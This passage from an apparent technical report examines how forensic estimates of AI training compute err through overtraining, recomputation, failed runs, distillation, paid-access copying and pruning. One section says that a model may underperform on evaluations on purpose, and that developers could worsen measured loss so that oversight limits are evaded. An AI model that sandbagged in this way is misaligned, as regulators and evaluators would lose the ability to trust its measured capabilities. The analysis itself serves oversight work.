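Overtraining wastes compute only if training compute is all that matters. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the 8-billion-parameter model saves about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token compared with its 34-billion-parameter equivalent. The extra training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The developer recovers that after the model has processed about 11 trillion tokens for users, which a popular product can easily exceed.

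The incentive to overtrain is stronger when a model will make many attempts at each problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, chose model size, training data and number of attempts together, under separate budgets for training and use. They gave each model 140 billion FLOP per token of output, roughly what the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla uses for a single attempt. A model with 8 billion parameters could make almost nine attempts on that budget. Each attempt by a smaller model is less likely to succeed, but the extra attempts more than made up for this, so the best choice shifted to much smaller models trained on much more data.

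Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models and then trained additional, heavily overtrained ones. These beat the Chinchilla-style models at the same inference budget, and they kept their advantage after fine-tuning. All these models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP are a long extrapolation. Even so, if developers overtrain more because of these results, forensic estimates will miss more of their training compute.

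There is also evidence from audio models that overtraining raises the loss for a given amount of compute. *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) compares a family of these models with the extrapolated results of compute-optimal training. Every model had a higher loss than the compute-optimal prediction for its budget. The gap was larger for the smaller models, the smallest of which was trained on 940 times the optimal number of tokens.

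Real language models vary widely. In the table below, most of the sizes and token counts come from a dataset by Epoch AI, and the last column applies the refitted law to each model:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Estimate too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| BLOOM | 176 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Nemotron-4 | 340 | 26 | 1.0 |
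| Llama 3.1 | 405 | 39 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 123 | 235 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32 | 554 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3 | 8 | about 1,900 | 5.5 |

Nemotron-4, Llama 3.1 and Mistral Large 2 each took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and overtraining hides less than half of the compute in each. The factor of 5.5 comes from a small model whose training compute is well below 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers of closed models seldom publish these numbers, so their largest models could be more heavily overtrained.

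Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models used about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. Under the refitted law, overtraining an ordinary dense model by that much makes the compute estimate too low by a factor of a little over 2.

The same reasoning is less reliable for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter but only 22 per total parameter, and Kimi K2 on 484 and 15.5. These models are heavily overtrained if only active parameters are counted, but close to the optimum if all parameters are. The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, so they don't show which count to use.

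Overtraining counts fully as final-run compute. Every token contributed to the finished weights, even if the last trillion contributed very little.

### Models that were too large

Gopher, at the top of the table, has hidden compute for the opposite reason. DeepMind trained its 280 billion parameters on only 300 billion tokens, at a time when developers generally thought that extra compute should go mostly into size. The final run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the refitted law, a model with 47 billion parameters trained on 0.89 trillion tokens would have reached the same loss with half that compute. DeepMind corrected this mix in Chinchilla.

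The formula may understate the penalty in extreme cases. Besiroglu and colleagues found a few models in the original Chinchilla data with losses up to 70% higher than models trained with similar compute. The five worst, which they excluded from their main fit, had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. The cause of their high losses is unclear.

Compute wasted on a poorly chosen model size also counts as final-run compute. This waste is now less likely to cause large errors, because the better balance of model size and training data has been public knowledge since 2022 and developers have no commercial reason to make a model too large to run cheaply.

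### Training that does not show up in the loss

Loss-based estimates leave out post-training, and that omission has grown. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, accounted for much of the difference.

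Estimates from loss miss the compute used for reasoning training, which is part of the final run. This missing compute was modest for the early reasoning models. In its estimates for OpenAI's o-series, Epoch AI allowed for additional training of 1% to 30% of the base model's compute. But it also found that reasoning training compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, far faster than pretraining compute, and warned that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. If it makes up half, an otherwise perfect estimate from loss is too low by a factor of 2.

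### Recomputation on the chips

The backward pass of training uses intermediate results from the forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction. Storing all these results takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them when needed.

The forward pass accounts for 2 of the 6 FLOP in the rule of 6, so repeating all of it once raises the total to 8, an increase of a third. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a developer who declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵.

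The repeated operations don't change the result, so they leave no trace in the weights. Whether they make a forensic estimate too low depends on how training compute is defined. The chips did perform them during the final run, but the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving them out. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, want to count them, because they think exclusions of this kind let developers leave large parts of their work uncounted. An investigator who uses 6 × N × D for the reference models has in effect adopted the definition that excludes repeated operations, and should say so when comparing the estimate with a legal limit.

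The errors from recomputation and overtraining multiply. If Mistral Large 2 had repeated every forward pass, an estimate that missed both would be too low by a factor of about 2.4 (1.8 for overtraining × 1.33 for recomputation).

### Crashes and restarts

Large runs use tens of thousands of chips for months, so hardware faults interrupt them. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and resume from the latest one after a crash. If crashes occur at random times, each destroys half an interval's work on average. With hourly checkpoints and four crashes a day, a developer would lose two hours of work a day and need about 9% more compute. Idle time during repairs adds to the cost of the run but not to its FLOP.

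Rewinding further wastes more compute. A developer who discovers that a 90-day run went wrong a week ago and returns to a checkpoint from before the fault loses about 8% of the run's compute. Even several such accidents would hide far less compute than overtraining a small model.

Both kinds of lost work are discarded branches of the run. They did not directly produce the finished weights, so they count only as project compute, although a developer's own log may well include them in the total for the run.

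### Failed runs and experiments

The gap between the final run and the whole project is by far the largest. Denain and Wu's spending shares mean that total research and development compute cost about 10 times as much as the final runs at OpenAI, 8 times as much at Z.ai and 4 times as much at MiniMax.

The figure for OpenAI comes from investor documents that journalists had seen. According to Epoch AI, these put OpenAI's 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research compute spread over several years in the accounts. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, so it counted $2 billion of research compute for 2024, for a total of $5 billion. The final runs came to about $500 million.

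GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that smaller figure. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle values of these ranges give a cost of roughly $400 million.

The remaining 90% went to small-scale tests of new ideas, basic research, machine-written training data and models that OpenAI never released, so not all of it went to failures. Some of it probably served several later models, so there is no single correct way to divide it among them.

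The ratios are probably smaller in FLOP than in dollars. If OpenAI got half as many FLOP per dollar from its experiments as from its final runs, its ratio of 10 would fall to about 6. MiniMax's figure is also uncertain because about 40% of its estimated final-run spending went on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls from 22.6% to about 12%.

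A forensic estimate is therefore much safer as a lower bound on project compute than on final-run compute. But the gap between the two may be smaller for companies that follow the leaders. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies can skip many experiments by learning from published work, rumours and the outputs of leading models. The high share of compute that MiniMax used for final runs fits this suggestion, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to test it. If the suggestion is right, the gap is smallest for the companies most likely to have trained on another model's outputs, so an overestimate of their final-run compute is more likely to exceed their project compute too.

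### Large runs with disappointing results

A model can also be less capable than an investigator would expect from its compute, as with the recent GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's chip counts and dates imply that its final training run took between 0.9 × 10²⁶ and 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, if the chips averaged 30% of peak speed. Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, the presumed base of OpenAI's o-series, is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 probably took several times as much compute as o3. Yet 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives GPT-4.5 a capability score of 137 and o3 a score of 149.

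An investigator who fitted a curve to reasoning models like o3 would conclude that GPT-4.5 took less compute than o3. One who used pretraining loss would conclude the opposite, because GPT-4.5 had the lower loss. OpenAI may not have wasted any compute on the pretraining, but GPT-4.5 lacked the reasoning training that had made o3 so capable, so its methods were worse than those of the reference models. In the bookkeeping formula, this means A is below 1 rather than W being high, but either one makes the estimate too low.

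Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, although previous generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. So even within one company, ranking models by training compute can give a different order from ranking them by ability.

### Models that show less than they can do

The discussion so far assumes that the investigator has measured the model's ability correctly. Scher and Thiergart warn that evaluators may fail to bring out a model's full abilities because they lack time, access or the right technique. A developer may also make a model underperform on purpose, or the model may do so itself. In all these cases a benchmark-based estimate of compute comes out too low, and the error is larger if nothing in the test results shows that the model can do better.

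Loss has the same problem. 凤凰网 reports that Kaplan thinks developers could change their training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable, and that this would cost them almost nothing. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same objection to limits on perplexity, which is loss on a different scale. They observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, though such a model would predict ordinary text badly.

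A small change in loss can hide a lot of compute, especially in a very large model. For the 8-billion-parameter model, raising the measured loss by 0.05 cuts the reference estimate by a factor of 3.4. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, whose loss under the law is much closer to the lowest possible, the same increase cuts the estimate by a factor of 17, from 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁴. A regulator using that estimate to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would clear a model that had used 3.6 times that much, even though the estimate would still be a valid lower bound.

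### What the lower-bound claim assumes

All these errors make the estimate too low, but by the bookkeeping formula, it is a lower bound only when W is at least A × R. The usual argument for a lower bound assumes that the developer inherited nothing from other models, which sets R to 1, and used no better methods than the developers of the reference models, which keeps A at or below 1.

If either assumption fails, whether the estimate is still a lower bound depends on the amount of waste, and large models may have little. Overtraining gives Llama 3.1 405B a W of only about 1.1. If a developer trained a model with the same proportions, using methods that needed 20% less compute than those of the reference models, A would be 1.25 and the estimate would be too high. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the estimate would not be too high unless A × R exceeded 5.5.

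The margin also depends on how much compute the reference models wasted. Suppose an investigator fits a benchmark curve to models that all used 1.8 times the compute they needed, as Mistral Large 2 did by the refitted law. If a developer then trains a compute-optimal model from scratch with equally good methods, the investigator's estimate for it will be 1.8 times the true figure. The investigator can avoid this by first replacing each reference model's compute with the least compute that would have reached the same loss.

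Anthropic reported that outside estimates for Claude were too high, which shows that the assumptions can fail for leading models. According to IT之家, some of the 2026 models were trained with well under 10²⁶ FLOP. Even with any waste included, those runs used less compute than outsiders had estimated, so the estimates were not lower bounds.

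## How far can distillation cut the compute of the final run?

Distillation can make a forensic estimate too high because part of a student model's ability comes from compute spent on its teacher. An investigator who compares the student's loss or test scores with those of models trained from scratch will infer the longer run that those models needed. R in the bookkeeping formula is then above 1, by an amount that depends on what the teacher passes on and whether the investigator measures loss or test scores.

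### What a teacher adds to each token

Ordinary text gives a model one right answer at each position, the word the writer used. If a sentence reads "She poured the tea into a cup", nothing in it shows that "mug" would also have been reasonable and "ladder" would not. A teacher model supplies a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 60% for "cup", 25% for "mug" and almost nothing for "ladder". From text alone, a student model would need about 300 sentences with the same opening to estimate the 25% with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points.

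To use these probabilities, the developer changes what the student is trained to minimise:

student's training loss = (1 − λ) × error on the actual next token + λ × mismatch with the teacher's probabilities

The student trains in the ordinary way when λ = 0 and learns only from the teacher when λ = 1. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) lists several explanations for why distillation works, including that it makes learning less noisy, but notes that researchers have not settled on one.

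A developer can also train a student on text that the teacher writes. This text gives only one word at each position, without the teacher's probabilities. The benefit comes from the content, because the teacher can write worked solutions to exactly the tasks the student should learn. Outsiders usually have to use this method. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, points out that even companies that copy a model at scale receive the same kind of output as any other customer.

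### A scaling law for students

Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. In one set of experiments, six compute-optimal teachers taught students of many sizes. In another, students of fixed size learned from teachers with different mixes of parameters and training data. The resulting law predicts the student's loss, L_S:

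L_S = L_T + (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁) × (A′/N_S^α′ + B′/D_S^β′)^γ′

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameter count and D_S the number of distillation tokens. L̃_S is the loss that the same student would reach if trained directly on that many tokens. The other symbols are fitted constants. The last bracket resembles the Chinchilla law and shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens, so the student's loss approaches the teacher's. The factors in the middle adjust for how strong the teacher is relative to the student. The law's predictions were within about 1% of the measured losses, even for models stronger than those used in the fit.

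The teacher's size and training data do not appear in the law, because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss. An experiment by Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, offers an independent check. They trained 24 teachers, with 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and 10 to 300 billion tokens, and used each to teach a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. Three of the teachers had nearly the same perplexity:

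| Teacher (parameters, tokens) | Teacher's perplexity | Teacher's training compute (FLOP) | Fall in student's perplexity, familiar kind of text | Fall in student's perplexity, other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, 300 billion | 10.2 | 3.1 × 10²¹ | 3.3% | 7.6% |
| 3.8 billion, 50 billion | 10.3 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| 8 billion, 30 billion | 10.0 | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 3.2% | 5.4% |

On the kind of text used in training, the three teachers helped the student almost equally, as the law predicts, although one took 2.7 times as much compute to train as another. On other text the benefit varied more. An investigator cannot work out lineage compute from the student's loss, because teachers trained with different amounts of compute can produce about equally good students.

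Busbridge and colleagues found that improving the teacher makes the student better up to a point and then worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. A very strong teacher's probabilities are harder for a small student to imitate. Lu and Liu saw the same effect in benchmark accuracy. Among teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters improved the student by 4.3%, and the one with 8 billion by only 2.8%. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar limit on useful teacher strength when the student learns from text it has written itself. A developer therefore cannot keep raising R by using ever stronger teachers.

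With enough tokens, ordinary training also does as well as distillation from an ideal teacher and better than distillation from any other. Distillation doesn't change what a model of the student's size can represent, so the lowest loss the student can reach is the same either way. Distillation gets closer to that loss when the number of tokens is modest. The compute at which ordinary training catches up rises with the student's size, so larger students benefit from distillation up to a higher compute budget.

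### How much shorter the student's run becomes

Busbridge and colleagues estimate that distilling a student with 500 million parameters to a loss of 2.4 takes about three quarters as much compute as training it directly, and that distilling one with 10 billion parameters to a loss of 2.2 takes about half as much. They say these figures include the teacher's training, but in the same passage they find that distillation never takes less compute than direct training when the teacher's training is counted. The figures presumably exclude it, which would make R about 1.3 for the smaller student and 2 for the larger.

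Lu and Liu's results suggest a similar range. Their best teacher lowered the student's perplexity on familiar text by 4.3%. Based on the models they trained without a teacher, matching that result would have taken about 70 billion tokens instead of 50 billion, so R is about 1.4. On other text, the best improvement was 8.9%, which corresponds to an R of roughly 1.7.

Overtraining can hide values this small. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters trains on 1 trillion tokens, using 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. If the teacher doubles the value of each token, the student reaches the loss that direct training would reach with 2 trillion. Under the refitted Chinchilla law, an investigator who knows only the loss gets a reference estimate of 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, 14% too high. An investigator who also knows the parameter count and solves for the tokens gets 9.6 × 10²² FLOP, twice the true figure. Knowing the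 parameter count removes the error from overtraining, which offset most of the error from distillation in the first estimate.

The student's size also limits the error. Under the refitted law, the reference estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model cannot exceed 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, however good its teacher. An estimate based on loss alone can therefore be at most about 7 times too high for this student, if its training methods, apart from distillation, are no better than those used for the models the law was fitted to. No comparable limit is known for estimates based on benchmark scores.

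### The cost with the teacher included

The full cost of distillation has three parts: training the student, running the teacher to produce its outputs, and training the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues count the operations in detail because they work with small models. With the usual approximation of 2 FLOP per parameter for each token processed, their formula becomes

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

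where N_T is the teacher's parameter count and D_T the number of tokens it was trained on. The teacher only has to make predictions on the student's text, so the second term has a 2 where the others have a 6.

Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student learns from a teacher with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The student's training takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, the teacher's outputs 8 × 10²³ and the teacher's training 3.6 × 10²⁵. The total depends on which parts count:

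| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Multiple of the student's run |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 4.8 × 10²² | 1 |
| Student's training and teacher's outputs | 8.5 × 10²³ | 18 |
| All three parts | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | about 770 |

No developer would train such a large teacher for one small student. When Busbridge and colleagues minimised the compute needed to distil a single student, the best teacher was only slightly larger than the student, because running a large teacher over so much text takes a lot of compute. A multiple like 770 arises when the teacher already exists for other reasons.

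### Why lineage compute is harder to underestimate

Busbridge and colleagues compared distillation with direct training, counting the teacher's training compute toward a single student. For the same total compute, direct training gave a lower loss, except at very large budgets, where the two were about equal. They consider this unsurprising, because otherwise distillation would be a better way to learn to predict text than optimising for it directly. Their argument is plausible and a fitted scaling law supports it, but neither proves that distillation can't do better.

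Lu and Liu's measurements agree. One of their teachers had the same size and the same amount of training text as the student, so total compute was 2.3 times that of the student's own run. Distilling from this teacher lowered the student's perplexity on familiar text by 1%. Doubling the student's training text instead would have taken less compute and lowered perplexity by 8%. The teacher that took the most compute to train raised the total to about 31 times that of the student's run but lowered perplexity by only 4%.

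Distillation can reach a given loss with a shorter final run than direct training, so the reference estimate is not a lower bound on final-run compute. But the estimate cannot exceed lineage compute if distillation never beats direct training once the teacher's compute is counted, and if the methods are no better than those behind the reference models. It can be far below lineage compute. For the 8-billion-parameter student, the highest possible estimate from loss is 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lineage compute.

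Busbridge and colleagues measured loss, but a simpler argument applies to most estimates based on benchmarks. If a student scores no higher than its teacher, its estimated compute is no higher than the teacher's. The student's estimate can then exceed its lineage compute only if the same method also overestimates the teacher's compute. A student taught by several models might combine their strengths and outscore each of them, but its lineage compute would then include the training compute of all of them.

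If the condition about methods fails, the estimate can be well above the lineage compute. Suppose a teacher took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a quarter of what the reference models would have needed for the same ability. An investigator would estimate 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the teacher, and the same for a student that matched it. If training the student and generating the teacher's outputs added 10²⁴ FLOP, the lineage compute would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the estimate would be about 3.6 times that.

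The result is also less certain for students trained on written text. Busbridge and colleagues expect their findings to carry over but did not test this. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that these scaling relationships come from pretraining on existing text.

### Teachers with many students or another owner

Large developers often use one teacher for several products. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta, which trained its small and medium Llama 4 models with the help of the larger Behemoth. Each student's lineage compute still includes all of the teacher's training compute, so the lower bound holds for each student. Adding up the lineage compute of the whole family would count the teacher's compute several times.

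If the teacher's compute is instead divided equally among the students, the bound can fail. Suppose a benchmark-based estimate for the 8-billion-parameter student is 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, ten times the compute of its own run. If the developer stores the teacher's outputs and reuses them for every student, each student's share falls below that estimate once there are more than about 85 students. If the teacher has to produce new outputs for each student, that alone takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP per student, so the bound holds however many students there are.

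When the teacher belongs to another company, an estimate can exceed even the student's project compute. If the teacher's methods were ordinary, the estimate would still be a lower bound on the lineage total, but the student's developer would never have controlled most of that compute.

### Machine-written text in pretraining

Distillation also happens during pretraining, when developers mix in text that other models wrote. For phi-4, Microsoft relied unusually heavily on such text, much of it generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating the text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining phi-4. Leaving that out lowers the total modestly. GPT-4o's own training is a much larger omission, since Epoch AI's estimated range for it starts at 10²⁵ FLOP.

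Models now generate more than ordinary text for training. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, they generated practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Epoch AI notes that existing rules for counting FLOP do not neatly cover this work.

Epoch AI also leaves the compute used to generate such data out of its own estimates. For an investigator who takes reference models from its database, R therefore measures how much a model gained from inheritance compared with those models. If the reference models used just as much machine-written text, R is 1 and the estimate of final-run compute needs no correction, even though all of the models depended on teachers.

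According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), developers increasingly use distillation to pretrain the best small language models. Many of the reference models may therefore have been distilled themselves. An investigator who fits a curve to such models will tend to underestimate the final-run compute of a small model trained without a teacher.

### Reasoning models distilled into small ones

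Much larger savings seem possible when the investigator relies on benchmark scores. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's measured ability with 3% of the training compute. But measuring R requires comparing the student with a directly trained model of equal ability, and that model might also have needed far less compute than the teacher to reach the slightly lower score. R may therefore have been well below 33.

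DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that this took about 4 billion tokens, from 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each. Distilling into the 32-billion-parameter student therefore took about 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 0.02% of the compute used to pretrain its Qwen2.5 base. The student also inherited that base model's weights, so distillation was not its only advantage. Epoch AI describes the students as learning from R1's probabilities, while Busbridge and colleagues describe them as learning from text that R1 generated.

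The students' scores depend heavily on the test:

| Model | MATH (competition mathematics) | GPQA (hard science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Epoch AI finds that distillation saved several times the pretraining compute when measured by GPQA, and several hundred times or more when measured by MATH. An investigator who inferred a student model's compute from MATH scores alone could therefore greatly overestimate it.

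Some of this saving comes from reasoning training in general, which raises scores even without a teacher. If the reference models had reasoning training too, R would be smaller.

### Copying through paid access

A company can obtain a rival's outputs by paying for the rival's service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. Training a model with 32 billion active parameters on that much text takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.2% of a legal limit of 10²⁵.

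Later accusations describe copying on a larger scale. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, mentions 151 million exchanges in one Alibaba campaign. If each exchange were 10,000 tokens long, the total would be 1.5 trillion tokens, as much as some models' entire pretraining data.

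These figures show how much text the companies may have collected, not how much compute they saved. The three US agencies report shorter development times and lower training costs but do not quantify either, and Anthropic refers only to a fraction of the time and cost.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. The Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) gives results from Anthropic's own tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4%, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8% and so failed about 44% more often.

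Developers can also make copying harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new measures cut the data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, R should fall for future models that depend on Claude's outputs. But data already collected remains usable, and a company can switch to a less protected teacher model.

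### How much followers gain

Epoch AI estimated in April 2026 that distillation lets a company with little compute get close to the leaders' broad abilities with several times less compute. It doubts that the saving reaches a factor of ten, except on narrow skills, and describes its evidence as patchy. The newsletter Interconnects calls the benefits "very jagged" because they vary widely between capabilities.

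Epoch AI's evidence is indirect. The Olmo 3 models beat the best open models of their size on multiple benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of their training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they were distilled from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, so comparing models on a broad set of tests would give a smaller saving than comparing them by voters' preferences.

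DeepSeek-R1 shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of distillation on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and makes a speculative guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for OpenAI's o1, which R1 roughly matched on some benchmarks. The US agencies allege that DeepSeek used outputs from American models to train R1. But DeepSeek also developed its own more efficient methods, so the tenfold difference can't be attributed to distillation alone. The guess for o1 could also be far off.

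*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators assume reusing another model, through distillation or related techniques, cuts training compute by a factor of up to about ten. It cautions that such figures come from experiments not designed to measure compute savings. The factor of ten is a ceiling on R alone, so a lower bound on final-run compute must also allow for better methods (A). If R could be as high as 10 and A as high as 3, an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP would support a lower bound of only about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

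Distillation is unlikely to replace all of a follower's own training. Epoch AI, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, argues that broad reasoning ability usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning. A follower that adds this training uses more compute in its final run, which lowers R for the model as a whole.

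## How much compute is saved by starting from existing weights?

A developer who downloads an open model and renames it has a model whose loss, test scores and parameter count all suggest a large training run, even though the developer's own final run took 0 FLOP. In this case R, the factor by which inheritance reduces the final run's compute, has no upper limit. Distillation still requires the developer to train the student model.

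A lower bound worked out from a finished model is always a bound on lineage compute, meaning all the compute used to train the model and any earlier weights it was built from. Someone else may have done that training, so no property of the weights can set a minimum on how much compute the present holder used.

Most developers who reuse weights also change them, in which case R depends on how much of the finished model's ability came from the starting weights.

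### Fine-tuning and continued pretraining

Fine-tuning is further training on a small, selected dataset, often to make a model follow instructions or handle one subject. Pistillo and Villalobos report that it typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pretraining, and sometimes less than 0.01%. An estimate from the finished model covers both stages, so it is about 100 times the fine-tuner's own compute if fine-tuning took 1% of the pretraining compute, and about 10,000 times if it took 0.01%. Fine-tuned models are common, and at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Llama.

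Such a small amount of training barely lowers the loss. Pistillo and Villalobos calculate from the Chinchilla results that a developer must increase a model's training compute by about 14.4% to lower its loss by 2%, the smallest improvement they consider distinguishable from noise. Benchmark scores can improve much more than the loss does, especially on narrow tasks. Researchers have also improved Llama 3.1 8B without training it further, by adding the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama 3.0 8B.

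Continued pretraining uses far more text, typically billions of tokens, to teach an existing model a new subject. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured how the benefit depends on the starting model. They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on D₁ tokens of web text, then on D₂ tokens of code or mathematics. For a model of a given size, the loss on the new kind of text followed

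L = E + A / (D₁^α₁ × D₂^(α₂ − α₃ log D₁))

where the constants are positive and fitted separately from those in the Chinchilla law. A larger D₁ gives the second stage a better start, but it also lowers the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. A heavily trained starting model therefore saves the most compute when the developer adds only a little training.

### Pruning a large model

Pruning removes the parts of a model that matter least, either whole layers or some units in every layer. The smaller model predicts badly at first, so the developer retrains it, usually to match the original model's outputs.

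The best-known savings come from Nvidia's Minitron models. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024) describes how the developers cut a 15-billion-parameter model down to 8 billion and 4 billion parameters. Each smaller model needed 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. But training the whole family, including the 15-billion-parameter parent, took only 1.8 times less compute than training all three models from scratch.

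*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) reports a 150-fold saving for a 4-billion-parameter model made from Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller model needed 94 billion training tokens, while Llama needed 15 trillion. This comparison omits an earlier stage in which the developers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 100 billion more tokens, according to *UniComp* (2026), before using it as the teacher. Including that stage and the compute for the teacher's outputs, all the work after Meta's release took roughly 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about 84 times less than Meta's original training of Llama 3.1 8B.

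The pruned model is less capable than the original, so neither 150 nor 84 is a value of R. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that the version with whole layers removed kept only 49% of the original's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 34% on a programming test. An inspector who relied on those tests would infer much less compute than went into Llama.

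*Small LLMs* (2026) gives a better basis for estimating R, because it compares pruned models with ones trained from scratch, all with 4 billion parameters:

| Origin of the model | Tokens after pruning, or from scratch | Loss | Average test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 10 billion | 3.11 | 46.8% |
| Trained from scratch | 30 billion | 2.80 | 55.5% |
| Pruned from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 2.62 | 63.3% |
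| Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B | 10 billion | 2.55 | 66.3% |

Both pruned models did better than the model trained from scratch on three times as much text, so R is above 3. If the loss from scratch keeps falling with the exponent of the refitted Chinchilla law, training from scratch would take about 120 billion tokens to match the model pruned from Llama (a loss of 2.55) and about 76 billion to match the other (2.62). R would then be roughly 12 for the first and 8 for the second. This extrapolation is uncertain because it relies on only two measurements.

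Llama had trained on 75 times as many tokens as the other parent, yet the losses of the two pruned models differ by only 0.07. This may be partly because the test text is the same kind of text that the other parent trained on. Still, a pruned model's loss is a poor guide to its lineage compute. Pruning also saved no compute overall in this case, because training the other parent on 200 billion tokens took 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about five times what the same extrapolation gives for direct training to the same loss.

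### Enlarging a small model

A developer can also start with a small model and add parameters. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) explains an early method called Net2Net. Suppose a unit in the network outputs 3 and passes this on with a weight of 0.8, so it contributes 2.4. The developer replaces the unit with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 0.4. Together they still contribute 2.4, and the wider model computes exactly what the smaller one did. The developer then adds a little random noise so that the copies can learn different things.

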